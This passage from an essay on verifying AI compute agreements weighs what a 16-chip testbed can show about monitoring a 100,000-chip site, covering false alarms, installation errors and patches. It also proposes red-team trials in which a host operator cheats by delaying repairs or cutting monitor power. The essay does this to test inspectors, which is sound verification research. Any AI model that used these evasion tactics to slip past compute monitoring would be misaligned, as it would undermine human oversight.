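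Seals and records helped the inspectors follow the container between stages, but they couldn't prove that the object had been a real warhead at the start. The information barrier had an easier task than it would have in a treaty, because recognising cobalt is simpler than recognising a weapon whose design is secret. The two countries continued to develop the barrier together and later joined the United States and Sweden in a partnership that held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017.

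The 1988 experiment involved rivals and real bombs, but each host wanted the measurement to succeed. The British and Norwegian teams could practise dealing with a distrusted partner because they were friends and nothing secret was at stake. Lucid's testbed resembles the British-Norwegian exercise. In a compute version of the 1988 experiment, country A's engineers would install and run their own taps on a small rack in country B, and B's engineers would do the same in A. Sixteen chips would be enough, since the governments would mainly be learning whether they could agree on customs checks, repairs and access to the room.

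### From 16 chips to 100,000

Lucid's testbed has 16 H100s, so even a perfect result there would be limited evidence about a site with 100,000 chips, which is 6,250 times larger. The testbed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the strictest proposed limit. Because a red team there can't carry out a full violation of even that limit, it has to run short pieces of forbidden work and assume that a longer run would look similar.

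The models are also smaller. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while the largest models take up several terabytes. A test on two servers can't show whether attestation works when one model is spread over many machines, or what a training run looks like when thousands of chips exchange data.

False alarms are even harder to judge from a small trial. In 18 months, 16 chips accumulate about 8,800 chip-days, which the large site would accumulate in roughly two hours. If the testbed raised no false alarms in that time, A could be 95% confident only that the large site would have fewer than about 34 a day. A pilot with 1,000 chips that also raised none in 18 months would lower that limit to about one every two days. It would also include the switches that connect groups of servers, so it seems a more useful next step than repeating the trial on another pair.

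Lucid Computing says that scaling up is unsolved, and that the hardest parts are handling the number of devices in the data path and making sure each is properly installed. If every server needed a management card and a network card, a site with 12,500 servers would need 25,000 devices. Fitting them would take 20 teams about 16 weeks at an hour per server. If 1% of the devices failed each year, somebody would have to open a server about once every working day, and each repair would give B a chance to tamper. Amodo's approach, which taps the links between groups of chips, would require far fewer devices.

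Installation errors could make the whole system ineffective. If the teams installed the equipment incorrectly on 1% of the servers, about 1,000 chips would not be properly monitored, which is enough to exceed the strictest limit in a month. Inspectors could rule out an error rate that high by checking about 300 randomly chosen servers and finding no mistakes.

B would also have many sites, with different chips, buildings and software, and each new combination could behave differently from the one in the pilot. Inspectors would need weeks to check every server at one large site, and they would have to divide their time among all the sites. As Lucid acknowledges, a pilot at a declared site cannot help with undeclared chips.

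If Intel keeps issuing security fixes at its recent rate, the testbed should go through about three rounds of them in eighteen months, which is enough to learn something about upkeep. The organisers could record how long each fix took to review and install, and which evidence A would have had to disregard in the meantime. They would learn much less about ageing parts, expiring support contracts or staff who lose interest after five years without an incident.

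### A host who doesn't cooperate

Lucid's host volunteered to take part, but under an agreement, B might delay a repair visit, blame every alarm on the cooling system or cut the power to a monitor at an inconvenient time. Ansari cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues called this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

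A pilot can test part of this by instructing the host to misbehave. An outside referee could secretly tell the institute's staff to follow the rules in some weeks and cheat in others, using any excuse a real operator might give. A separate team would receive only the evidence A would receive, and would decide each week whether to accept it, ask for more or accuse the host. As in the test with opened chip enclosures, 30 cheating weeks without a miss would put the team's miss rate below about one in ten. The organisers would need about as many honest weeks to estimate how often the team would accuse an innocent host, so the pilot would take more than a year.
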